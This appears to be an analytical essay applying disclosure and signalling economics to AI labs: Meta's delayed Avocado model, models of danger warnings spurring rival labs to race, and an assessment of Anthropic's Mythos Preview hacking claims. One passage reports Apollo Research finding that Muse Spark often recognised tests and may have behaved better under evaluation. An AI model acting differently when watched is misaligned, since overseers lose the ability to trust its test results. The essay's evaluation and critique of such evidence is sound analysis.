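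Voters can force the incumbent to talk only if they believe that silence makes one particular answer at least 90% likely. Yet he has the same reason to stay silent whichever answer is true. Gieczewski and Titova rule out such beliefs by asking whether some group of senders could announce a joint deviation and all gain if the audience believed them. Here the incumbent could say that he would stay silent whatever the truth was, which would give voters reason to keep their original odds, so silence is the only outcome that passes the test.

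Suppose investors and regulators know that a lab's model is either weak or dangerous, with equal odds, and need to be 90% sure which it is before they act. Investors would sell if the lab proved that the model was weak, and regulators would step in if it proved that the model was dangerous. If the lab stays silent, both groups remain only 50% sure, so neither acts.

This protection depends on each audience wanting strong evidence before it acts. Suppose investors sell once they think weakness is 40% likely, and regulators step in once they think danger is 40% likely. If silence leaves the two equally likely, it sets off both reactions, and the lab would do better to admit which problem it has and face only one.

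### When a strong lab can afford silence

A lab may also be silent because it doesn't expect anyone to think it is weak. Economists call this countersignalling, where the strongest senders skip a signal that middling ones feel obliged to send. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) illustrates it with a job interview. Applicants have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer, and there are as many low applicants as high ones. Medium and high applicants both have good school grades and can mention them for free. Low applicants would have to lie, which costs them at least 300 because they might get caught. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who recommends every high applicant, half of the medium ones and none of the low ones.

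Suppose the employer expects only medium applicants to mention their grades. A medium applicant who mentions them is valued at 700. One who keeps quiet is equally likely to be taken for a high or a low applicant, which is worth 650 on average, so medium applicants do better by mentioning their grades. A high applicant can count on the boss and gets 900 by keeping quiet, but only 700 by mentioning the grades. High and low applicants therefore both keep quiet, and the employer relies on the boss to tell them apart.

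Even an imperfect recommendation can make silence the better choice for high applicants. If the boss is wrong about a quarter of the high and low applicants, a high applicant who keeps quiet can expect 712.5, slightly more than the 700 from mentioning grades. Once the boss is wrong more than about 28% of the time, high applicants do better by mentioning their grades. In a 1995 experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, people playing high-quality senders often learned to countersignal when the receiver had extra information like this, but almost never when the receiver lacked it.

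For an AI lab, the former boss could be a customer, an independent tester or a partner with early access. A leading lab with a model on sale can leave an ordinary benchmark out of its announcement and trust these people to report that the model is good. Leaving it out is much riskier when only the lab's own staff use the model, since outsiders may hear nothing about it. A good reputation doesn't fully replace outside reports. In Feltovich and colleagues' model, countersignalling works only if the receiver will have some information that the sender hasn't seen when deciding whether to signal. Anything both sides already know, such as a reputation, becomes part of the receiver's starting beliefs.

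Harbaugh and To show that those starting beliefs can still make silence safer when disclosure is free and outsiders can check it. They also find that silence is easier to sustain when the standard is easy to meet. In one of their examples, applied here to labs and rescaled, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and outsiders get one report on each lab. The chance that the report is good equals the lab's quality, so a lab with a quality of 60 has a 60% chance of a good report. If no lab discloses anything, outsiders value a lab at 67 after a good report and 33 after a bad one.

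The example can also include a benchmark with a pass mark of 40. A lab that barely passes can expect to be valued at about 47 if it says nothing. If it announces the pass, and outsiders suspect that only borderline labs would announce one, it is valued at only 40. Better labs expect even more from silence, so they have no reason to announce a pass either. Once the pass mark is above 50, passing is impressive enough that even a borderline lab gains by announcing it. A leading lab's silence about an easy benchmark therefore means little, but its silence about a hard new one that rivals are boasting about should still count against it.

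Harbaugh and To's data on academics fit this pattern. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 economists with PhDs used a title in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at universities without them. But academics in the stronger group may just have different habits. Both models also have a stable outcome in which strong senders disclose, so outsiders need to know a lab's usual practice before they can interpret its silence as confidence.

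Countersignalling also works only for strength. Few customers can check whether a model is safe, so a lab can't rely on them to vouch for safety results it leaves out. Lab B's reputation for strength helps it with investors but hurts it with regulators, because it has fewer innocent explanations for withholding a model. When it withholds one, the probability of weakness rises only from 15% to 18%, which should hardly trouble investors, but the probability of danger rises from 40% to 73%.

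### Meta's Avocado delay

In March 2026, Meta looked more like Lab A. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many people the year before. Fortune reported that Meta had also delayed its larger Behemoth model, first to June 2025 and then to "fall or later", because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. So outsiders had good reason to suspect weakness if the company's next model, Avocado, didn't appear.

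On 12 March, *The New York Times* reported that Meta had delayed Avocado to May or later. According to The Decoder's summary, Avocado was weak in reasoning, programming and writing. It was better than Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5, but not as good as Gemini 3.0. *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (Rajan, Nair and Paul, 2026) cites its own source, who ranked Avocado the same way. As one would expect of a company whose own model wasn't good enough, Meta's AI leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for its products, though they had not made a decision.

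Meta replied that its next model would be "good" but, more importantly, would "show the rapid trajectory we're on". In its statement, Meta didn't dispute the test results or claim that safety was the reason for the delay. Reuters pointed out that the statement was nearly word for word what chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told investors in January. By Grossman's argument about vague sellers, investors could already have concluded in January that the model would not be the best available, since a company that expected to lead would have said so.

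Meta's shares fell the next day, although reports differ on how far. *Meta Stock on Sidelines Amid Reported AI Delays* (Martin, 2026) put the drop at 2% that morning, while other technology shares were rising. *"New era for humanity" delayed* (Lapshin, 2026) reported a fall of 4.5% during trading. *Meta Platforms Inc Stock (META) Moved Down by 3.29% on Mar 13* (TradingKey, 2026) reported that the sector fell 0.47%, and named regulatory pressure as another cause of Meta's drop.

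Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, on 8 April, sooner than the report had suggested. It was the first model from the AI unit Meta had set up the previous year, and presumably the one known internally as Avocado. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) described it as competitive but not dominant. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, against 92.7% to 94.3% for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but beat all of them on a difficult health benchmark. Meta acknowledged that it was still behind in coding and long autonomous tasks, so the leaked account of a somewhat weak model seems to have been about right.

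The launch also gave some evidence of how readily Meta withholds models over safety concerns. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes good results less reassuring. Meta found early signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in a small subset of its alignment tests, but decided that it was "not a blocking concern for release", as Kahn reported. One decision isn't enough to estimate how often Meta withholds models for safety, but it is a reason to favour weakness over danger as the explanation the next time a Meta model is late.

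The price fall gives a rough idea of how much bad news investors had already assumed. Suppose that before the leak they thought there was a probability q that the model was late and behind its rivals, and that this would reduce Meta's value by L. The share price would already have been lower by q × L, so confirmation of the bad news would take off only the rest:

fall on the leak = (1 − q) × L.

If investors had treated the silence as certain bad news, q, the probability they put on bad news before the leak, would have been 100%, and the leak would not have moved the share price. TradingKey's figures imply that the shares fell about 2.8% after subtracting the sector's fall. The value of q this implies depends on L, the fall if the bad news had been a complete surprise. It is 44% if L was 5% and 72% if L was 10%, and the fall alone can't show which is right.

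The April rise in Meta's shares might help estimate L. The shares gained 6.5% on launch day, when the Nasdaq rose 2.8%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026). If the remaining 3.7 points came from investors reversing everything they had deducted for a late, weak model, q was about 24% before the leak. But if Meta's shares normally move 30% more than the market, the same calculation gives 6%. Neither figure is very reliable, because other news also affected the shares on both days.

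The timing is a bigger problem. Press reports in December had said to expect Avocado in the first quarter, and the leak came on 12 March, almost three weeks before the quarter ended. Investors had not yet seen Meta miss a date, so they had hardly any silence to discount. Their reaction shows that the delay was news to them, not that they had ignored a suspicious silence. Testing whether investors ignore such a silence would require a lab that let an expected date pass without comment, and its share price from the weeks before anyone learned the reason.

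## What a danger warning tells rival labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could read the same reports of Meta's delay as investors, and for them it was good news that a competitor had fallen behind. A danger warning can have the reverse effect, impressing investors but persuading rivals to hurry. A lab that is ahead therefore has a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous model.

### News that pleases one audience and provokes another

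*Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) models a firm whose news reaches investors and a competitor at the same time. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates the model. In that version, investors value the firm at its expected worth, and the competitor takes an action that hurts the firm if it expects the firm's worth to be above a threshold. Disclosure is verifiable and free.

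Suppose again that benchmark scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a rival speeds up its own research if it expects a lab's score to be at least 70, which makes the lab lose 50 points. In that case, labs with scores from 0 to 40 and from 70 to 90 can stay silent while all the others publish. Silent labs average 40, so investors value silence at 40 and the rival doesn't speed up. A lab with 85 stays silent because publishing would leave it with 35, less than the 40 it gets from silence. A lab with 95 publishes because it would still have 45. A lab with 60 also publishes, because its score is too low to worry the rival.

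A third of the silent labs in this example are strong, and the rival can't identify them because weak labs stay silent too. If only strong labs stayed silent, the rival would know that a silent lab was strong and would speed up.

However, this kind of silence is fragile. Full disclosure is always a stable outcome in Wagenhofer's model, and it is the only one in this example if the lab loses 45 points instead of 50 when the rival responds. In Suijs's model, a lab also loses a fixed amount by publishing, which rules out full disclosure but can lead labs to hide only middling scores. Suppose a lab loses 5 points by publishing and 60 if the rival responds, which it does to any score of 40 or more. Labs with scores from 40 to 50 can then stay silent, while weaker labs publish to show that their scores are too low to trigger a response.

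Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied the same problem for a firm raising money. *Signaling with Capital Structure Revisited* (Wanzenried, 2002) describes their model as one in which the firm issues debt and then competes with a rival that doesn't know how strong demand is. The rival can learn about demand from the deal and adjust its behaviour. Gertner and colleagues found that the reasonable outcomes are those that give the firm the highest profits on average, before it pays its investors. Often this means that firms with good news and firms with bad news choose the same deal, so neither investors nor the rival can tell them apart. By this logic, two labs about to sell shares might describe their unreleased models in similar terms even if one was far ahead.

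### How a warning reveals progress

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview prompted Ding to apply the two-audience problem to danger warnings, where the lab wants to reach defenders instead of investors.

Unlike its rival, the lab knows whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and whether its research is advanced, meaning that the lab has passed a milestone but the rival could still catch up. Only a lab with evidence of danger can publish a warning, and it can also choose to stay silent. A warning proves that the danger is real but contains no direct information about the lab's progress.

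The rival can still infer something about the lab's progress, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. In Ding's example, 20% of projects turn up a danger. Of those, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest, so 22% of all projects are advanced. If the rival learned of a dangerous finding at random, it would raise its estimate that the lab was advanced from 22% to 70%.

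The rival then decides whether to bring forward its next investment, such as a training run. Speeding up is more valuable if the other lab is advanced, because the rival then has a lead to close. But speeding up costs money and makes an accident more likely, and a confirmed danger raises that risk further. The rival therefore speeds up only if its confidence that the other lab is advanced reaches a minimum level, called the pursuit threshold.

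In the example, speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the lab is advanced and nothing otherwise. It costs 3, plus another 3 if the danger is confirmed. If m is the probability that a lab giving a warning is advanced, the rival gains by speeding up when

10m > 3 + 3, so m > 60%.

More generally, the threshold is

(c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L),

where v_H is the value of speeding up when the lab is advanced, v_L is the value when it isn't, c is the ordinary cost of speeding up, and h is the extra cost of doing so when the danger is confirmed. With no news at all, the rival would expect to gain 2.2 by speeding up and lose 3.6, so it keeps to its plan.

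The lab warns when its own gain exceeds its expected losses. It gains b = 4 from a warning, through a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward. It loses k by preparing the warning, which includes work such as getting outside validation and removing details that attackers could use. The value of k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses another 3 and any other lab loses another 1. So if the rival speeds up with probability x, an advanced lab warns when k is below 4 − 3x, and any other lab warns when k is below 4 − x.

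If the rival never sped up, both kinds of lab would warn a third of the time, and 70% of the warnings would come from advanced labs. That is above the 60% threshold, so the rival would want to speed up. But if it always sped up, advanced labs would warn 8% of the time and other labs 25% of the time. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced labs, so speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

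The stable outcome is in between. Among labs with a dangerous finding, 18.18% of advanced labs and 28.28% of the others give a warning. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced labs, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not. The rival speeds up after 60.61% of warnings, a figure that is close to 60% only by coincidence. A lab that would have to spend 3 to prepare a warning gives one if it isn't advanced and stays silent if it is, even though the evidence of danger is the same.

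If the return from warning is 1 or less, it is also possible that no lab warns. Each lab would fear that its rival would take any warning as proof of an advanced project and speed up. Ding argues that this silence shouldn't last, because less advanced labs have less to lose from warning first. The rival should therefore attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced lab and not speed up.

### What the rival learns from silence

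Ding's example doesn't include figures for what can be inferred from silence, but they can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, uses 1,650 projects so that all the numbers are whole.

| Project | Warns | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and advanced | 42 | 189 |
| Dangerous, not advanced | 28 | 71 |
| No danger found, advanced | 0 | 132 |
| No danger found, not advanced | 0 | 1,188 |
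| Total | 70 | 1,580 |

Of the 1,580 silent projects, 260 are dangerous and 321 are advanced. A rival or regulator who hears nothing should therefore lower their estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to about 16.5%, and of advanced progress from 22% to about 20.3%. Both changes are small because most labs with a dangerous finding don't report it.

When a lab like Lab B doesn't release an expected model on time, rivals have reason to think danger is more likely. The absence of a warning, however, is slight evidence against danger, because the lab could have published one only if it had found something.

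Among labs with a dangerous finding, 73% of those that stay silent are advanced, compared with 60% of those that warn. A regulator who studied only voluntary warnings would therefore underestimate how advanced dangerous projects tend to be.

A leak can therefore provoke a rival more than a warning would. If the rival unexpectedly learns that a silent lab has evidence of danger, it should think the lab is 73% likely to be advanced. That is well above the pursuit threshold, so the rival would certainly speed up. After a voluntary warning, it would speed up only 61% of the time.

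### Whether warnings make accidents less likely

A warning can prevent accidents by helping defenders, but it can also cause them by making the rival hurry. In Ding's example, the probability of an industry-wide accident is 3.6% if nobody can give warnings. A warning lowers the probability by 3 percentage points for the project concerned, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4 points. Warnings therefore reduce the risk if the rival speeds up after fewer than three-quarters of them.

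Voluntary warnings always meet this condition if the lab's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The lab has to pay to prepare the warning and may lose business to a faster rival, so it would issue one only if the defenders' work prevented more accidents than the rival's haste caused.

A subsidy for warnings can break this link, because a lab might warn for the money even when warning increases the risk. Ding works out the effect for several levels of subsidy.

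| Subsidy | Lab's return from warning (b) | Chance the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 100% | +0.077 |

The lab would lose only 25 in an accident while its rival would lose 100, so without a subsidy the lab undervalues warnings. A modest subsidy therefore helps here, but each increase also makes the rival more likely to respond. Once the lab's return exceeds 4.95, warnings do more harm than good.

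This harm would be hard to notice from the warnings themselves. Until the return reaches 6.6, advanced labs account for 60% of warnings however large the subsidy is. A higher subsidy encourages more advanced labs to warn, but the rival responds by speeding up more often, which discourages just enough of them to keep the share at 60%. Someone checking only whether warnings were accurate and which labs gave them would see no change in either. (If rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up, the advanced share rises somewhat with the subsidy, but by less than it would if rivals didn't respond.)

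The changes in the table are tiny compared with the 3.6% baseline, and Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effects matters more than their size. Real labs may also get informal rewards for warning, such as customers or prestige. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". If a warning brings such rewards, a lab's willingness to issue it no longer proves that it makes accidents less likely. That willingness also isn't proof if patches mainly protect the lab's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

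### Telling defenders without telling rivals

A lab could avoid provoking its rival by giving the evidence to defenders confidentially. Ding adds this option to the example with b at 4 and assumes that a confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the accident probability by 2 percentage points instead of 3. This reduces the lab's return from 4 to 3.75.

The chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up then falls from 60.61% to 8.33%. An advanced lab gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially and loses 3 if a public warning makes the rival speed up, so the two options are equally good for the lab when the rival speeds up after one in twelve public warnings. If the rival sped up more often than that, all the advanced labs would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to respond to the public warnings that remained. If it sped up less often, no lab would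 report confidentially, and so many public warnings would come from advanced labs that the rival would not ignore them.

About a third of the advanced labs that report choose the confidential channel, while the other labs report only in public. Advanced labs still account for 60% of public warnings. Defenders hear about roughly 32% of dangerous findings, up from 21%, and the reduction in accident probability grows from 0.0244 to 0.1593 percentage points. As long as the subsidy is the same for both channels, raising it doesn't make the rival respond more often.

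The rival's restraint depends on a confidential report being worth almost as much to the lab as a public warning. If publicity made a public warning worth 1.25 more to the lab, the rival would speed up after about 42% of public warnings. If the gap were more than about 1.8, no lab would use the confidential channel. A channel that leaked would also appeal much less to the advanced labs that need it most.

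Secrecy has another drawback if labs are trying to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If capabilities get too far ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high enough, even without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible.

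Firms find it harder to keep holding back if their internal progress stays hidden until deployment, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. News of progress is harmful in Ding's model because it makes the rival hurry, but it helps in Fudenberg and Koh's because the prospect of a quick response discourages firms from starting a race. A confidential channel for dangerous findings therefore suits labs that are already racing better than labs that have agreed to pace themselves. Labs might get both benefits by keeping the details of a danger confidential while letting rivals verify each other's overall progress, but neither model tests that combination.

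### When news of a lead discourages rivals

Ding assumes the rival still has a chance of catching up. If the lead were unbeatable, news of progress would discourage the rival from investing, so advanced labs would have an extra reason to warn. Silence would then be stronger evidence that a lab was not advanced.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) examines both responses in a race where a firm needs two breakthroughs to win. A firm that learns its competitor has made a first breakthrough works harder if it has already made one itself, but is discouraged if it hasn't. In the paper's numerical results, firms reveal a breakthrough immediately only when research is so difficult that the other firm will probably stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, they never reveal it, because they expect the other firm to catch up soon. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate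 Research Results* (Gill, 2008) similarly finds that a leader may disclose results to show that it is committed to a project and get a rival to leave.

*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) found that drug companies invested less in an area of medicine after a strong rival disclosed the start of an early trial there, and more after a weak rival did. An AI lab with a strong reputation might therefore deter some competitors by warning about a dangerous model, while the same warning from a lesser-known lab might encourage them. But a lead in AI can't keep competitors out of a market the way a drug patent can.

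A rival's response also depends on how similar its project is to the leader's. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that can announce a pending patent. The announcement can deter a follower whose project is quite different, since the patent may make competing too costly. It encourages a follower whose project is very similar, because the leader's success suggests that the follower's project will work too. Angenendt and Ganglmair's data on American companies' press releases fit this account, since announcements are more frequent in industries where research projects are less similar. Leading AI labs work on similar models, and a danger warning doesn't give the lab exclusive rights, so it seems more likely to encourage rivals than to deter them.

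In a laboratory race, people who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports this result from its main analysis of 338 people, who were matched in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option moved them 1.5 steps instead of 1 and had a higher immediate payoff, but it increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied.

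That result came from an exploratory analysis after the experiment's planned hypotheses had failed, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included. The experiment found firmer evidence that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. Participants also knew the state of the race and didn't have to infer it from a warning. The experiment therefore supports Ding's assumption about how a rival behaves once it believes it is behind, but doesn't test whether a warning would make it believe that.

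### What the model leaves out

The warnings Ding considers contain no capability results, so a rival has to infer the lab's progress from the danger alone. Anthropic's announcement also summarized benchmark results. A rival that has those results learns less from the lab's decision to warn, so Ding's figures need adjustment before they apply to this case.

It is also hard to tell from public evidence whether a particular warning made a rival hurry. OpenAI expanded a programme giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but it had been running the programme since February. Giving defenders more access also isn't the risky acceleration that Ding's model describes. Ding gives a better example, from mathematics, of a lab responding to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question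 about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows how quickly a lab can redirect its research, but the news was about a rival's success, not about danger.

The model has only one rival. With several, a warning could lead more than one to speed up, which might add to both the accident risk and the lab's losses. The warning could also discourage some rivals and encourage others, depending on their chances of catching up.

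Finally, Ding models whether a lab publishes a warning, but not whether it releases the AI model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies the release decision in a contest between attackers and defenders. A public release gives both sides the new model at once, and withholding it from everyone leaves both with the old one. Defenders do best if they get the new model first, because they need time to test and install patches, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. The lab weighs this benefit against what it would lose by delaying the public release, and in the paper's calculations it chooses to give defenders early access. But those calculations rely on language models' estimates of what AI can do for each side, and they leave out rival labs, which might hurry in response.

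## Claims that a model is too capable to release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking to release to the public. The warning was also a boast, because only a capable model could be dangerous in this way.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applies the same suspicion to system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved. Companies publish these documents voluntarily, and the essay suggests that they make their products sound frightening because fear is good advertising.

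### Four tests of a danger claim

Four questions help to judge whether a lab's claim that a model is too dangerous to release is credible. Does withholding the model cost the lab revenue? Can outsiders check the claim? Did a rule set in advance require the lab to withhold the model? Does another explanation fit the decision just as well?

The revenue a lab loses by withholding a model rules out fewer explanations for the decision than one might expect. Suppose a strong model would earn the lab 100 on the market, a weak one would earn 10, and the publicity from a danger warning is worth 20. Releasing a dangerous model also lowers the lab's expected payoff by 90, through lawsuits, lost trust and harm to other people, to the extent that the lab cares about their safety.

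| Model | Gain from releasing it | Gain from withholding it with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 20 |
| Strong and safe | 100 | 20 |
| Strong and dangerous | 10 | 20 |

A lab with a strong, safe model would lose 80 by pretending the model was dangerous, so it releases the model. A lab with a weak model gains by pretending, but outside testers can catch the lab because its model will fail their tests. If a lab gives up real revenue and lets outsiders confirm that its model is strong, danger is the remaining explanation.

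This reasoning fails if a strong model would have earned little anyway. Suppose the lab has too few chips to serve many customers, so releasing a strong, safe model would bring in only 15. The lab then also does better by warning than by releasing, and its model will pass any test of strength. Rival explanations therefore matter a great deal, and a shortage of computing power is a more serious objection than it may sound.

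Before it knows how its next model will score, a lab can commit to withholding any model that scores above a certain threshold. It then can't choose to warn only when a warning is convenient, provided the rule is specific and the lab can't rewrite it when a result comes in.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI made the best-known early claim of this kind in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible passages of English. It released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a replica.

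OpenAI did badly on most of the four tests. It had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up little revenue. No published threshold obliged it to hold the model back, and a wish for publicity would explain the announcement just as well. Outsiders could at least try the smaller versions and see that the model was good for its day. The lack of misuse suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger, although the staged release may have helped by giving people time to prepare.

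The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that several people who wrote the 2019 announcement later moved to Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He thinks they have used the same "scare, hype, release" routine ever since.

### What Anthropic announced about Mythos Preview

The public learned about Mythos in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally exposed. The company replied that it was being "deliberate" about the release because of the model's strength. On 7 April it published the system card, its first for a model that it was not putting on general sale. It attributed the decision not to sell the model generally "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills.

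The main finding was that Mythos Preview could discover zero-days, flaws that a program's developers don't know about, and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

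Anthropic gave partners access through Project Glasswing. It started with 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and added more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The system card also included less impressive results. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at turning known flaws into attacks, but nearly all its successes relied on the same two bugs, and the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. An outside tester found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs. The company would have had little reason to publish these limitations if it only wanted to frighten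 people.

Still, the document contained much that would appeal to investors. Anthropic estimated from a range of benchmarks that its models had begun improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the point it chose to separate the earlier trend from the later one. It attributed the faster progress to advances by its human researchers, but declined to describe those advances publicly because the details were sensitive.

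### What outsiders could check about its hacking ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

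The second test was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from initial exploration to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much computation it could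 use, so the results may understate its ability.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had failed every time. As in the earlier tests, neither network had defenders.

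Anthropic clearly had a strong model, so it wasn't using claims of danger to hide weakness. It is harder to say whether the model was unusually dangerous, because OpenAI soon had a similar one. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, though AISI's later post says 3 of 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on the expert exercises in AISI's comparison, and that its difference from GPT-5.5 was within the margin of error.

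The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale. If GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview were equally capable, either OpenAI was reckless or Anthropic could have released its model with suitable safeguards.

The research group Epoch AI disputes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable at hacking. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch explains that some of the comparisons showing a tie used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and that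 others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The two intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Epoch's index also mostly measures how well a model can exploit a flaw that somebody has already pointed out. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is weaker.

### The dispute over the flaws it found

At first, outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools. Anthropic also had not published a false-positive rate, which would show how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't real. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she adds that keeping the model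 private prevented independent experts from validating the claims and let the company present its secrecy as a public service. Ajder, another commentator in the same article, thought the claims looked substantial and didn't see them as "security theatre".

Other critics looked for evidence behind the claim of thousands of zero-days. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, observed that the system card's section on hacking contains no count of zero-days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, the claim rested on just 198 manual reviews.

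Anthropic had a legitimate reason to withhold the details, since describing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look. It partly addressed the problem by publishing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can work out the contents from it. Once the flaw has been fixed and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written that description by April. Until then, the hash proves only that some document exists, and nobody outside the company can check what it contains.

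Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May answered the question about false positives. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and as serious as claimed. If the rest were similar, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so the original claim of "thousands" looks reasonable.

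Some results on well-tested software were worse than that average. Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Only one was a vulnerability, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws when the Glasswing project was nearly five months old. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger. Developers had fixed 202 of those and Anthropic had withdrawn 245, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the findings were real. But those withdrawals make up about 9% of the ledger, as one would expect if 91% were real. The share that appears real will fall if Anthropic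 withdraws many of the roughly 2,100 reports that developers have received but not confirmed as fixed.

Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Among the flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The model found real flaws but overstated their severity.

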